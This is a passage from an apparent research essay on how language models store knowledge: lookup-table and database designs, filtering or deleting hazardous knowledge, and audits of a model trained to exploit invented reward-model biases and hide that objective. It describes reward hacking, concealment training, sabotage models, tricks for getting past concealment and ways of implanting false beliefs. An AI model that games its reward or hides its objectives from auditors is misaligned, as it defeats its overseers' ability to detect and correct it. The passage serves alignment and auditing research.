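| Rarely used component | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Removing the rarely used component changes all four weights to 2. Because the edit changes every weight and deletes none, the memory can't be attributed to any one of them.

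As with ROME edits, reducing recitation by editing one part of the model doesn't show that the passage was stored there. The singular-value edit, which ignores curvature and keeps the components that contribute most to the matrix, worked about as well on layer 21 as the curvature edit did on layers 23 to 25. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) left the MLPs unedited and switched off 729 of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2 XL, chosen because the model could predict Wikipedia text without them. Of 5,590 memorized 16-token continuations, the model could still produce only 315, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved slightly. A different test selected a different set of heads, and switching those off also greatly reduced recitation.

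For safety purposes, facts can be only partly separated from mechanisms. Researchers can suppress much of what a model has memorized and keep most of its logical reasoning, but the model also loses arithmetic and largely retains common facts. This kind of edit would be a poor way to remove one dangerous fact, especially a well-known one. A cleaner separation probably requires a model designed from the start to keep its facts in a separate memory.

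## Keeping facts apart by design: separate memories and withheld knowledge

Developers may be able to avoid the damage that Goodfire's edit did to arithmetic by deciding before training where the model will store facts, or which facts to leave out of its training data.

### A table inside the model

In January 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published Engram, a design that adds a large lookup table to a transformer. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that ordinary transformers waste their early layers on work that a table could do. In one example they cite, a model's vector at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented Wales in the first three layers, then the title, and Diana only at layer 6. Google DeepMind had proposed treating the early layers as a lookup table, and Engram uses an actual table.

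At each token, it works as follows:

1. Engram merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 per cent.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three. At "Wales", these are "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".
3. Eight hash functions convert each of these sequences into eight row numbers, and each row holds a short vector. Engram joins the 16 short vectors into one long vector, e.
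4. A gate compares e with the residual stream and calculates a number α between 0 and 1.
5. Engram multiplies the retrieved information by α, blends in a little from earlier positions, and adds the result to the residual stream.

The merged vocabulary allows nearly 10^15 three-token sequences, far more than any table has rows, so many sequences must share a row. But two sequences that share a row under one hash function will rarely share one under the other seven, so their long vectors still differ.

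The gate uses the formula

α = σ(h · k / √d),

where h is the residual stream, k is e multiplied by a trained matrix, d is the number of entries in h, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Engram first rescales h and k so that their entries have a typical size of 1. DeepSeek's main model has 2,560 entries in h. If we ignore any trained scale factors, a cosine similarity of 0.1 between h and k gives an α of about 0.99, while −0.1 gives about 0.01. Even a slight mismatch with the context can therefore shut out a retrieved vector, for instance when a phrase has a different meaning in this text.

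Cheng and colleagues plotted the gate and found that it opened most at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way". It also opened for stock phrases such as "By the way", so the table holds common wording as well as knowledge about the world.

An ordinary model does not store a fact in a fixed place, but in Engram anyone can calculate which rows of the table a phrase will use from its tokens alone, before the model runs. This also makes it practical to keep the table in a computer's main memory instead of a graphics processor's much scarcer memory. In DeepSeek's tests, a table of 100 billion parameters stored this way slowed the models by at most 2.8 per cent. However, the rows for a name contain lists of numbers that other phrases share, not a readable statement about the person.

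### How large the table should be

Cheng and colleagues then asked what share of a model's parameters should be in the table. They took mixture-of-experts models and moved some of the parameters that are inactive for any given token from the experts to the table, keeping the total size and the computation per token constant.

The table worked best with 20 to 25 per cent of the idle parameters, at both 5.7 and 9.9 billion total parameters. In the larger model, this lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109, or by less than 1 per cent. A table with 60 per cent of the idle parameters did about as well as no table, and larger tables did worse. A language model can evidently do some of its work more efficiently by lookup than by computation, but a table can't replace the rest of the computation.

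They also trained two models of 26.7 billion parameters on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 5.7 billion of its parameters in Engram tables.

| Test | Content | No table | With table |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Facts about people, places and works | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 |
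| DROP | Questions about a supplied passage | 55.7 | 59.0 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 50.9 | 55.9 |

The model with the table did better on every test, but the gains were smallest on the two tests that depend most directly on stored facts. The researchers' explanation is that the table assembles names and phrases, which leaves more layers for reasoning. In support, they found that the vectors in layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled those in about layer 12 of the other model.

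### Switching the table off

To see what Engram's table contributes, Cheng and colleagues suppressed its output in the trained model. Scores on factual tests fell to between 29 and 44 per cent of their original values, with TriviaQA the lowest. Scores on reading comprehension tests, where the prompt supplies the text, stayed at 81 to 93 per cent. The curvature edit did far less damage to recall, which suggests that recall depends much more on the table than on what that edit removed.

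The researchers warn that the model never trained without its table, so switching the table off can also cause failures unrelated to missing knowledge. They therefore focus on the factual and reading tests, where the contrast is clearest.

They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's knowledge. The result also fits another explanation, in which the table mainly identifies the name and later layers supply the facts. Without the table, the model would still contain those facts but could not retrieve them. Reading comprehension would survive because a model can find an answer in a passage without recognizing the people in it. This would also explain why adding the table hardly helped on PopQA. A researcher could test this explanation by swapping the rows for two athletes and checking whether the teams the model names for them also change, but this requires access to the model.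 DeepSeek had not released the weights as of March 2026, according to Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL*.

### A database outside the model

Engram's table still consists of trained numbers. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) moved facts out of the network into a human-readable database of 54.6 million entries. Each entry links an entity and a relation to a value, such as "Napoleon" and "birthplace" to "Ajaccio".

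They try to move only some knowledge into the database. To write about Napoleon's birth, a model should know without looking it up that people have mothers and are born at a particular time and place, because this helps with many other sentences. The date, the town and his mother's name help with very few, so they belong in the database.

The researchers had a language model annotate about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, inserting a query and its answer wherever a fact of this kind appeared. They trained small models, with 124 to 382 million parameters, on the annotated text. The loss excluded the answers, so training rewarded a model for writing the right query but not for memorizing the answer. When the finished model writes a query, a program finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value, and the model continues generating text.

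Two tests measured factual accuracy. In one, the models wrote short biographies, and the score reflected the share of their claims that a trusted source supported. In the other, they completed a sentence with a missing fact, and an answer counted if the right word was among the first five.

| Model | Biographies | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 |
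| Same size, with the database | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Same model, database disconnected | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 60.5 |

With the database, the small model performed almost as well as one about 18 times its size. The comparison somewhat favors the small model, because it trained only on Wikipedia while Llama 2 trained on much broader text. Another common approach is to put whole articles in the prompt. For a model with 355 million parameters, this worked better than the database on missing facts (75.8 against 58.7) but worse on biographies (20.1 against 23.9).

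With the database disconnected, the model still completed 38.5 per cent of the sentences correctly. Some of these answers are probably guesses. For example, one test sentence describes Jaideep Sahni as an Indian "actor", a word a model could guess without any information about him. But Zhao and colleagues accept that some factual knowledge remains in the weights. The biographies provide little evidence about this, because the ordinary model got so few biographical facts right that the disconnected one could hardly do worse.

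Deleting a fact is easy with this design. The researchers adapted a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and gave it a standard test of forgetting, which uses 20 questions about each of 200 fictional authors. They deleted the database entries for 5 per cent of this material. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never had those facts, and the model answered other questions as well as before. The strongest competing method, which changes the weights, made the model somewhat worse in general.

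One can check that the old entry is gone, which is not possible after a ROME edit. However, the model might still infer the fact from other entries or have memorized it anyway. The method also covers only facts that fit into a single entry. Zhao and colleagues have not tested it on large models, and they leave open whether it can support complex reasoning.

### The cognitive core

A model that can look facts up may need to store very little knowledge in its network. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, argued in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that researchers should find ways to remove some of a model's knowledge and keep a "cognitive core". This core would be "stripped from knowledge but contains the algorithms", as quoted in Global Advisors' *Quote*. According to Web Directions' *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he speculated that it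 might need only about a billion parameters.

Karpathy thinks too much knowledge can make a model reason worse. In an interview passage in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he describes using coding models on nanochat, which he had written in an unusual style. The models kept misinterpreting the code because they had memorized too well how people on the internet typically write such programs.

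Some evidence supports Karpathy, who wants to take knowledge away from the model. Zhao and colleagues found that their models did as well as ordinary ones on five tests of language understanding, and the curvature edit left logical reasoning almost intact. Engram improved reasoning, but it did so by adding a store of knowledge to the model.

The main objection is that reasoning needs background facts. A doctor who doesn't know that some blood-pressure drugs can cause a persistent cough has no reason to look it up, and so may not ask a coughing patient about their medicines. A model with a good search tool but little knowledge would have the same problem. Calculation can also depend on stored entries, such as the table of last digits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even if the model knows what to look up, a chain of lookups takes several steps, whereas a model with the facts in its weights can sometimes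 combine them in one.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* raises the related concern that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

This objection applies to a core with no facts, but Karpathy proposes removing only some. At 2 bits per parameter, a billion parameters could still store up to 2 billion bits. A sensible core would keep the facts that are useful in many situations and look up the rest, much as Zhao and colleagues divide knowledge about Napoleon. Nobody has established how much background knowledge difficult reasoning needs, so the figure of a billion parameters is a guess.

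### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A model that stored few facts would also store few dangerous ones. But developers who are worried about one subject can leave documents about it out of the training data and keep the rest.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested withholding biological knowledge that could help someone cause harm. They were particularly concerned with models whose weights anyone can download, since users can retrain these models and developers cannot recall them. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the training data.

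The filter has two stages. A program searches every document for terms from a list and approves those that contain fewer than two, which clears more than 90 per cent of the documents with very little computation. A small classifier can then select which of the remaining documents to remove. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes everything the list flags, about 8 per cent of the main training data. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

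Measuring the result was hard because models can do well on multiple-choice tests without knowing the subject. On the public test the researchers started from, always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 per cent, compared with 25 for random guessing. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them.

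On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but somewhat better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

### Teaching the model what it missed

Developers more often try to suppress dangerous knowledge after training, but other researchers have typically undone this suppression with at most a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing protection. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to the dangerous subject quickly undid the protection in those other models but made no difference to the filtered ones.

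The likely reason is that a model with suppressed knowledge still contains it, and further training only has to make it accessible again. A filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning, which it can still do with enough data and computation. The retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the test is weak evidence of what a government or a large company could achieve.

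The researchers also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false information by training models on documents that an AI system had rewritten to be wrong. This did not improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### When the information is in the prompt

Filtering removes knowledge but leaves the ability to use it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, based on summaries of scientific papers, that a non-expert would find hard without the summary and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary. Cheng and colleagues saw the same division when they switched off Engram's table. For filtering, this division is a weakness because a user could supply the missing information or let the model search for it.

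O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the information is easy to find, a person could use it without the model. But a model might still save that person time by explaining and combining what they find.

Filtering works better when combined with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes dangerous material. Adding circuit breaking also prevented the model from using such material when it appeared in the prompt. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and put the material in the prompt.

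The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The researchers suggest training one model without the knowledge and connecting it to a specialist database only for trusted users. A vetted laboratory could then get expert help from the same model that everyone else uses without the database.

### The trouble with labels

Filtering can only be as accurate as the labels used to choose what to remove. Anthropic reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) that filtering reduced a model's above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 per cent and preserved its beneficial capabilities. The model still did noticeably better than chance on that test.

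A stricter classifier removes more useful text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier from the *Deep Ignorance* study is set to catch 98 per cent of hazardous documents, only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. A more lenient classifier would miss more hazardous documents, and larger models can learn more from the few that get through.

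Shilov and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, propose a method that tolerates such mistakes. Instead of leaving the knowledge out, they confine it to parameters that they can delete later. In each layer, they reserve a small part of the model, such as one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. What happens next depends on the label:

- For text on the chosen subject, the model uses all its parameters to make predictions, but only the reserved ones change.
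- For text that is clearly about something else, the reserved parameters are off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- For unlabelled text, training proceeds as usual.

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

The first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1 per cent as many. Filtering would have missed all 144 million unlabelled tokens, and the model would have learned from them in full.

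This works because the reserved parameters soon become the part of the model that is best at Spanish. The researchers measured how strongly different texts would change each parameter, and found that Spanish text mainly affects the reserved ones even when it is unlabeled. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

### Relearning biology

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. Wikipedia's own classifier labeled whole articles by topic, so the model could still learn some biology from an article on medicine.

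The removable parameters gave a better trade-off than filtering out either biology alone or biology together with medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general ability, the model knew less biology than the filtered models did. But it needed 5 to 6 per cent more computation than an ordinary model to become as good at other subjects.

The researchers then retrained each model until it predicted biology articles as well as one that had learned the subject normally:

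| Method | Steps needed | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Deleting the reserved parameters | 350 | 92 million |

The small advantage over filtering out biology alone may not mean much. Among models that were equally good at general text, the advantage disappeared in the later stages of retraining. The gap between all three methods and unlearning is far larger, which suggests that deletion really removed most of the knowledge.

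These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help anyone do harm. The researchers also expect that the model could use the deleted knowledge if someone put it in the prompt.

### One model with sixteen settings

Filtering a subject out of the training data withholds it from everyone, including people with good reasons to want it. In July 2026, AE Studio and Anthropic published GRAM, a method that lets a developer choose which sensitive subjects to make available for each use (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*). GRAM adds a small group of neurons to every MLP layer for each subject, and text on that subject mainly trains its own group. With four subjects, a single training run produces a model that can be used with any of 2⁴ = 16 combinations of subjects,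 whereas filtering would require 16 separate models.

The four subjects in their main test were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialized kind of code. Each had only about 0.25 per cent as much text as the general data. In a model of 800 million parameters, deleting a group removed the knowledge nearly as well as filtering did and barely changed general ability. Retraining on harmful data was about as ineffective at restoring the knowledge as it was with a filtered model.

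The method worked at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the deleted subject. But they were better at it than smaller models, so a very large model might be good enough at it to be dangerous even after the deletion.

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with a simpler alternative, in which developers filter the data, train the model, and then add a separate set of small matrices for each subject. The two methods performed about equally well in the main test. GRAM was better when several subjects were switched on together and when half of the data had no labels. With half of the data unlabeled, GRAM also removed knowledge better than filtering.

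Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and isn't sure that it ever will. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions, which every commercial assistant must do. They also removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier is likely to miss the same kinds of document repeatedly.

### Controlling knowledge without explaining it

A model can be dangerous because of the facts it has stored, even if every mechanism in it is harmless. The same circuits could recall a fact about a virus and use it to answer a question whether the user wants to make a vaccine or a weapon, and they would also be used to answer questions about athletes. Even if the circuits are as readable as LawrenceC hoped, an inspector could understand all of them and still not notice that the model has stored dangerous facts.

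Developers can control facts without explaining how the model stores them. Nobody has shown that the neurons in GRAM's virology group are any easier to interpret than the ones that store which sport an athlete plays. But the developers don't need to interpret them, because they know which text trained the group and can measure what the model loses when they remove it.

This control requires developers to know in advance which subject is dangerous and to have labeled examples of it, so it suits established fields such as virology much better than isolated facts that nobody thought to look for. A capable model might also infer some of the missing knowledge from the general science it still has, just as networks inferred unseen connections in memorized graphs. Some facts become dangerous only because of what a particular model does with them. For example, a description of how developers train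 and test their models is harmless to most readers, and few filters would remove it.

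## Facts about its own training: a model with a hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a study in which facts about AI training changed what a model did. They trained a version of the Haiku model on invented documents about errors in how developers score a model's answers. They taught it to exploit some of those errors and to hide this, and then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

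### Fifty-two invented biases

Developers usually train a chat model partly on scores from a second network, called a reward model. The reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they prefer, and the chat model learns to write answers that get high scores. If the reward model predicts these preferences wrongly, the chat model can learn to write answers that score highly but that people don't like.

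The invented documents described 52 such mistakes, or biases, and attributed them to a fictional study at the University of Oxford. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate, and lower scores to answers to health questions that tell the user to see a doctor. A model that acted on the second bias might not tell someone who was vomiting blood to get help.

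Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. The training had three stages:

1. The model trains on the documents as plain text, as if it had come across them in its original training data.
2. It learns to exploit the biases when it answers questions. In the original study, the model first imitated answers that did this and then went through reinforcement learning. The replication used pairs of answers and trained the model to prefer the one that exploited more biases. Both studies kept five of the biases out of this stage.
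3. It learns concealment. Another AI system tries to get the model to reveal its objective, and training favours the answers that don't.

Before the third stage, the Llama model explained its behavior when asked. When one user asked why it kept recommending documentaries, its answer cited the Oxford study and the scoring bias behind the recommendations. After the third stage, its answer to the same user was simply that it considered the suggestions valuable. In tests, the rate at which the model disclosed the bias fell to nearly zero.

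### Exploiting biases without a reward

The five biases that the researchers held back test whether the model learned a set of habits or something more general. One is a supposed preference for poems that end with a rhyme about the poem itself. The original model never received a reward for adding such a rhyme, yet it did so about 85 per cent of the time when Lindsey and colleagues asked it for a one-line poem. Another bias favours telling users to call the emergency services whenever the law comes up. When asked for the top law schools, the model listed five and then reminded the user to call 911 if they ever witnessed a crime.

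The model seems to have learned a short rule, to do whatever reward models rate highly, and to have taken the details from documents it had read. If so, it should also apply the rule to biases that were not in those documents. To test this, researchers put a news article in the prompt that attributed a new preference, such as one for bullet points, either to reward models or to somebody else, such as a mathematician. During training, the original Haiku model's tendency to favour reward models' preferences over those of others grew by 11 percentage points. The increase in the Llama replication was small and could have been chance, so the evidence for a general rule is stronger in the original model.

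*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies a kind of inference that might explain this, in which a model can use facts from earlier training to make sense of later examples. A model rewarded for putting chocolate in soup could connect the reward with the documents about reward models, and start to exploit the other biases those documents describe. The result depends on the training method, however. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the Llama model only to imitate answers that exploited biases, it exploited the held-back biases less than it had after training on the documents. They suspect that some of these answers left out a held-back bias where it could have been used, and that the model learned to leave it out too.

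Training on documents can change a model's behaviour without any rewards. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents about fictional tests of a model called PRISM-4. In one set of documents, the tests showed that PRISM-4 flatters its users. When told in the prompt that it was PRISM-4, the trained model flattered its users, although it had read only descriptions of this behaviour and no examples of it in conversation. The model could already act like whoever it was told it was, and the documents supplied the facts about how PRISM-4 behaves. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that stored facts have no effect until a separately trained mechanism uses them to do harm.

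### What uses the stored facts

Lindsey and colleagues looked inside the original Haiku model with the method they had used on addition. They trained a 10-million-feature substitute for its MLPs on text that included the invented documents but no conversations. One feature was active almost exclusively in passages about the Oxford study or the biases it reported.

They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements. When they formatted these as a conversation between a person and an assistant, the feature was active in all 100. Without that format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Five related features behaved similarly. Training had tied the stored material to the role of assistant, so it was active even when no bias was relevant.

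Suppressing these features made the odd behaviour much rarer:

| Behaviour | Rewarded in training? | Normal | Features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem | No | 48% | 12% |
| Telling the user to call 911 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |

(The first row gives the probability at the point where the extra rhyme would begin. The other two come from 50 continuations of the answer about law schools.)

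Chocolate was a partial exception. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but the bias features contributed only weakly. Features for herbs and other recipe-related concepts contributed more, because training had apparently connected them directly to chocolate. Rewarded behavior can thus come to depend less on the fact behind it, and might persist even if that fact were deleted. In this case, suppressing the bias features was still enough to change the answer to "vegetables".

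### The blind audit

According to *AuditBench*, four teams looked for the objective without knowing it in advance, and three found it. A team can attempt this task only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic's researchers therefore gave the same task to AI agents, which could start afresh as often as needed. The agents could talk to the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools.

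A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many at once and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The key tools were the interpretability tools and a search engine that searches the training data by meaning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the success rates may be higher than they would be on a new problem.

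Conversation was less productive, even with tricks to get around the concealment training. One trick is to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and another is to have it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person. In the original study, the first revealed something about the biases in 1.2 per cent of samples and the second in 11.4 per cent. Both revealed practically nothing in the Llama replication.

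In the audit, searching the training data showed what the model could have learned, and the features showed when it was using that information. These methods worked without anyone explaining how the model stores 52 biases, so the audit supports treating storage as a black box, as Google DeepMind had recommended after studying how models recall facts about athletes.

But the interpretability tool's developers had trained it on the invented documents, an advantage that an ordinary auditor would lack. In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used a ready-made sparse autoencoder for Llama. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn, they found one that was also active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending films or adding needless decimal places. The same feature was active on the invented documents. But in the unmodified Llama, it responds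 mainly to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers did not run an audit, and they aren't sure the feature would have helped one. An auditor who knew it as a chemistry feature might well have ignored it.

### Which hidden behaviours are easiest to find

*AuditBench* makes a broader comparison using 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, from flattery to a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents about it and half from example conversations, and all of them were then trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any one of them was right.

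With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second AI system to write openings for many different texts, which the model then continued outside any conversation. With this tool, the agent succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, probably because those models had been trained on thousands of similar texts and tended to reproduce them. Sparse autoencoders helped little on average. On a model biased against AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 attempts to 8, but the text-continuation tool raised them to 15.

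Averaged over all the tools, agents were right about 51.3 per cent of the time for the models above, and 22.2 per cent of the time for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training. Behaviour learned from stored facts may therefore be easier to uncover than behaviour learned through practice, since the facts can be recovered as text. This is a reason to worry less about stored knowledge, though it may not apply to commercial models. The documents in these experiments all dealt with one subject and were used in a short burst of training at the end, whereas a dangerous fact in ordinary training data could be a few sentences among trillions of words.

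The other encouraging result comes from *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and wrongly accused neither of two harmless ones. This result has a similar limit, because the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

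### Searching the store or studying what uses it

On one reading of the hidden-objective study, the model was untrustworthy because one mechanism turned any reward-model flaw it knew about into behavior, and another kept it from disclosing this. The knowledge itself was not the danger, since safety researchers would want a model to know about such flaws, and many real papers discuss them. Both mechanisms are shared across the flaws, and Lindsey and colleagues could study the first and partly switch it off. An inspector who understood both mechanisms would not need to read the list of biases.

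The opposing reading is that nobody can recognize the mechanism without knowing some of the facts. To an auditor who doesn't know what the model has read about reward models, a reminder to vote and a rhyme at the end of a poem look like harmless quirks and seem unrelated. Lindsey and colleagues could label the crucial feature because they had the documents it responded to. The AuditBench agents did not know what their target had learned, and they sometimes missed the meaning of good evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that only passed the tests. Its features pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

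I find the second reading more persuasive on how auditors find a problem, and the first more persuasive on what they should do after finding it.

In these experiments, the search that helped was of the training data rather than the network. Such a search can work only if the developer has kept the data and the fact is somewhere in it.

### A fact that no document states

A model can also learn a fact that none of its training documents states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues finetuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with meaningless names, such as "City 50337". One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. That distance places the city on a circle around Sydney, a distance to a second known city normally narrows this to two points, and a third identifies the city as Paris, though no example gives its real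 name.

The researchers left out known cities within 2,000 kilometres, so that a nearby city wouldn't reveal the location, and added noise to the distances. After training the model on about 5,000 examples for each place, they asked which country City 50337 is in and what people eat there. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and it did consistently better than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses. When the researchers instead put up to 200 examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed, so the trained model had probably worked out the location during training rather than when asked.

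Training might favour the inference because it gives a shorter description of the data. A model that has already learned the world's geography can store one link, from City 50337 to Paris, instead of thousands of separate distances. This link is not explicit in the training data, and neither is the geometry that networks form when they memorize graphs.

Models in the same study inferred a coin's bias from individual tosses and a function's definition from input-output pairs. They were unreliable, especially on complicated structures, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them. Although both models are now old, the study is still a good reason to doubt that searching or filtering documents one at a time can account for everything a model knows.

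The same kind of inference might apply to character. A few harmless biographical details can together identify a person, just as distances can identify a city. Finetuning can change a model's persona on topics well beyond the subject of its training data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses models that learned to write insecure code and then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. One explanation is that a language model learns to simulate many characters, and that such training makes an unpleasant one more likely to appear. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that the rate at which a trained persona appears in one domain often predicts its rate in others. In both cases, the training examples already displayed bad conduct or the persona itself, so the results are only indirect evidence about what training on harmless facts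 could do.

### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

If a fact is in no document, an auditor has to find it in the model and then judge whether the model believes it or can only repeat it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tests of belief. A model that believes a fact should use it in tasks where it matters only indirectly, maintain it when challenged, and represent it internally the way it represents true statements.

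Researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world where it was true, generated 40,000 documents set in that world, and finetuned the model on them, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. Without precautions like this mixing, the model brought up the fact in answers to unrelated questions.

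The implanted facts affected much more than direct answers. For example, the cake model used 450°F when it wrote code for a smart oven. Most beliefs survived a four-turn debate with another AI system and a warning that the model's finetuning had included something false. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Stating the fact in a persuasive prompt also changed how the model did related tasks, but the model often dropped these beliefs when challenged. AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME, did badly on nearly every test. It could change one answer without changing much of what should follow from it.

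Finetuning worked less well when the fact contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. There may be no single answer to whether such a model "really" believes the law.

To test internal representations, the researchers trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones, and it classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true. A stricter probe, trained with other implanted facts, picked out most of the falsehoods in a smaller model. It missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended. Where the probe succeeded, it may have detected traces of the artificial documents' style rather than disbelief, because those documents contained more words expressing surprise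 than normal web text.

Implanting facts this way takes a new round of finetuning each time. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would believe any statement placed in a marked part of its prompt. On simple questions about statements it had never seen, Qwen3-8B acted on the statement without citing the prompt 9 per cent of the time before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 other facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. Its beliefs held up less well under challenge than those implanted by separate finetuning.

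The researchers also looked for signs of private disagreement by translating the activity of the model's middle layers into words. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared when it processed a false statement, but in the trained model they appeared no more often than for a true statement. When the researchers added reinforcement learning that penalized any mention of the prompt, the model appeared to believe more, but they warn that this trained it on what they were measuring.

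Their study also found that implanting a single false fact by finetuning weakened the model's general ability to tell real people, places and things from invented ones, although its scores on standard tests held up. The new method mostly avoided this problem.

### Beliefs about the model's own situation

Many of the beliefs that matter for safety vary between conversations, unlike cake temperatures or the location of Paris. Lewis Smith, who has worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, raised this in a discussion of how to detect deception, in response to a proposal that involved identifying the fact behind a model's current output and looking it up inside the model. He could imagine this working for some static facts, such as Paris being in France, although he cited the athlete study as evidence that even those might be difficult. He doubted that it would extend to "the model thinks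 that this safeguard is adequate", or to a model's failure to find security flaws in a particular program.

The model could not have stored the second kind of belief in advance, because the safeguard may not have existed when it was trained. It has to form a judgement from the context it is given, using many stored facts and mechanisms at once. Smith also asked whether an inspector would need to find every representation of a fact beforehand, or whether the model computes some of them only when the fact comes up. The model might also form no judgement at all. Smith pointed out that a model can output what it predicts someone wants to hear without registering whether it is true, so there would be no contrary belief to find.

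He accepts that some such states may have simple representations, and objects only to assuming that all of them will. The direction for being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an encouraging example, as are the bias features in the Haiku model, which were active whenever it acted as an assistant. But an active feature for reward-model biases only shows what information the model is using, not whether the model takes itself to be in training at that moment or expects anyone to score the answer.

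## A memorized trigger: how little storage harmful conduct needs

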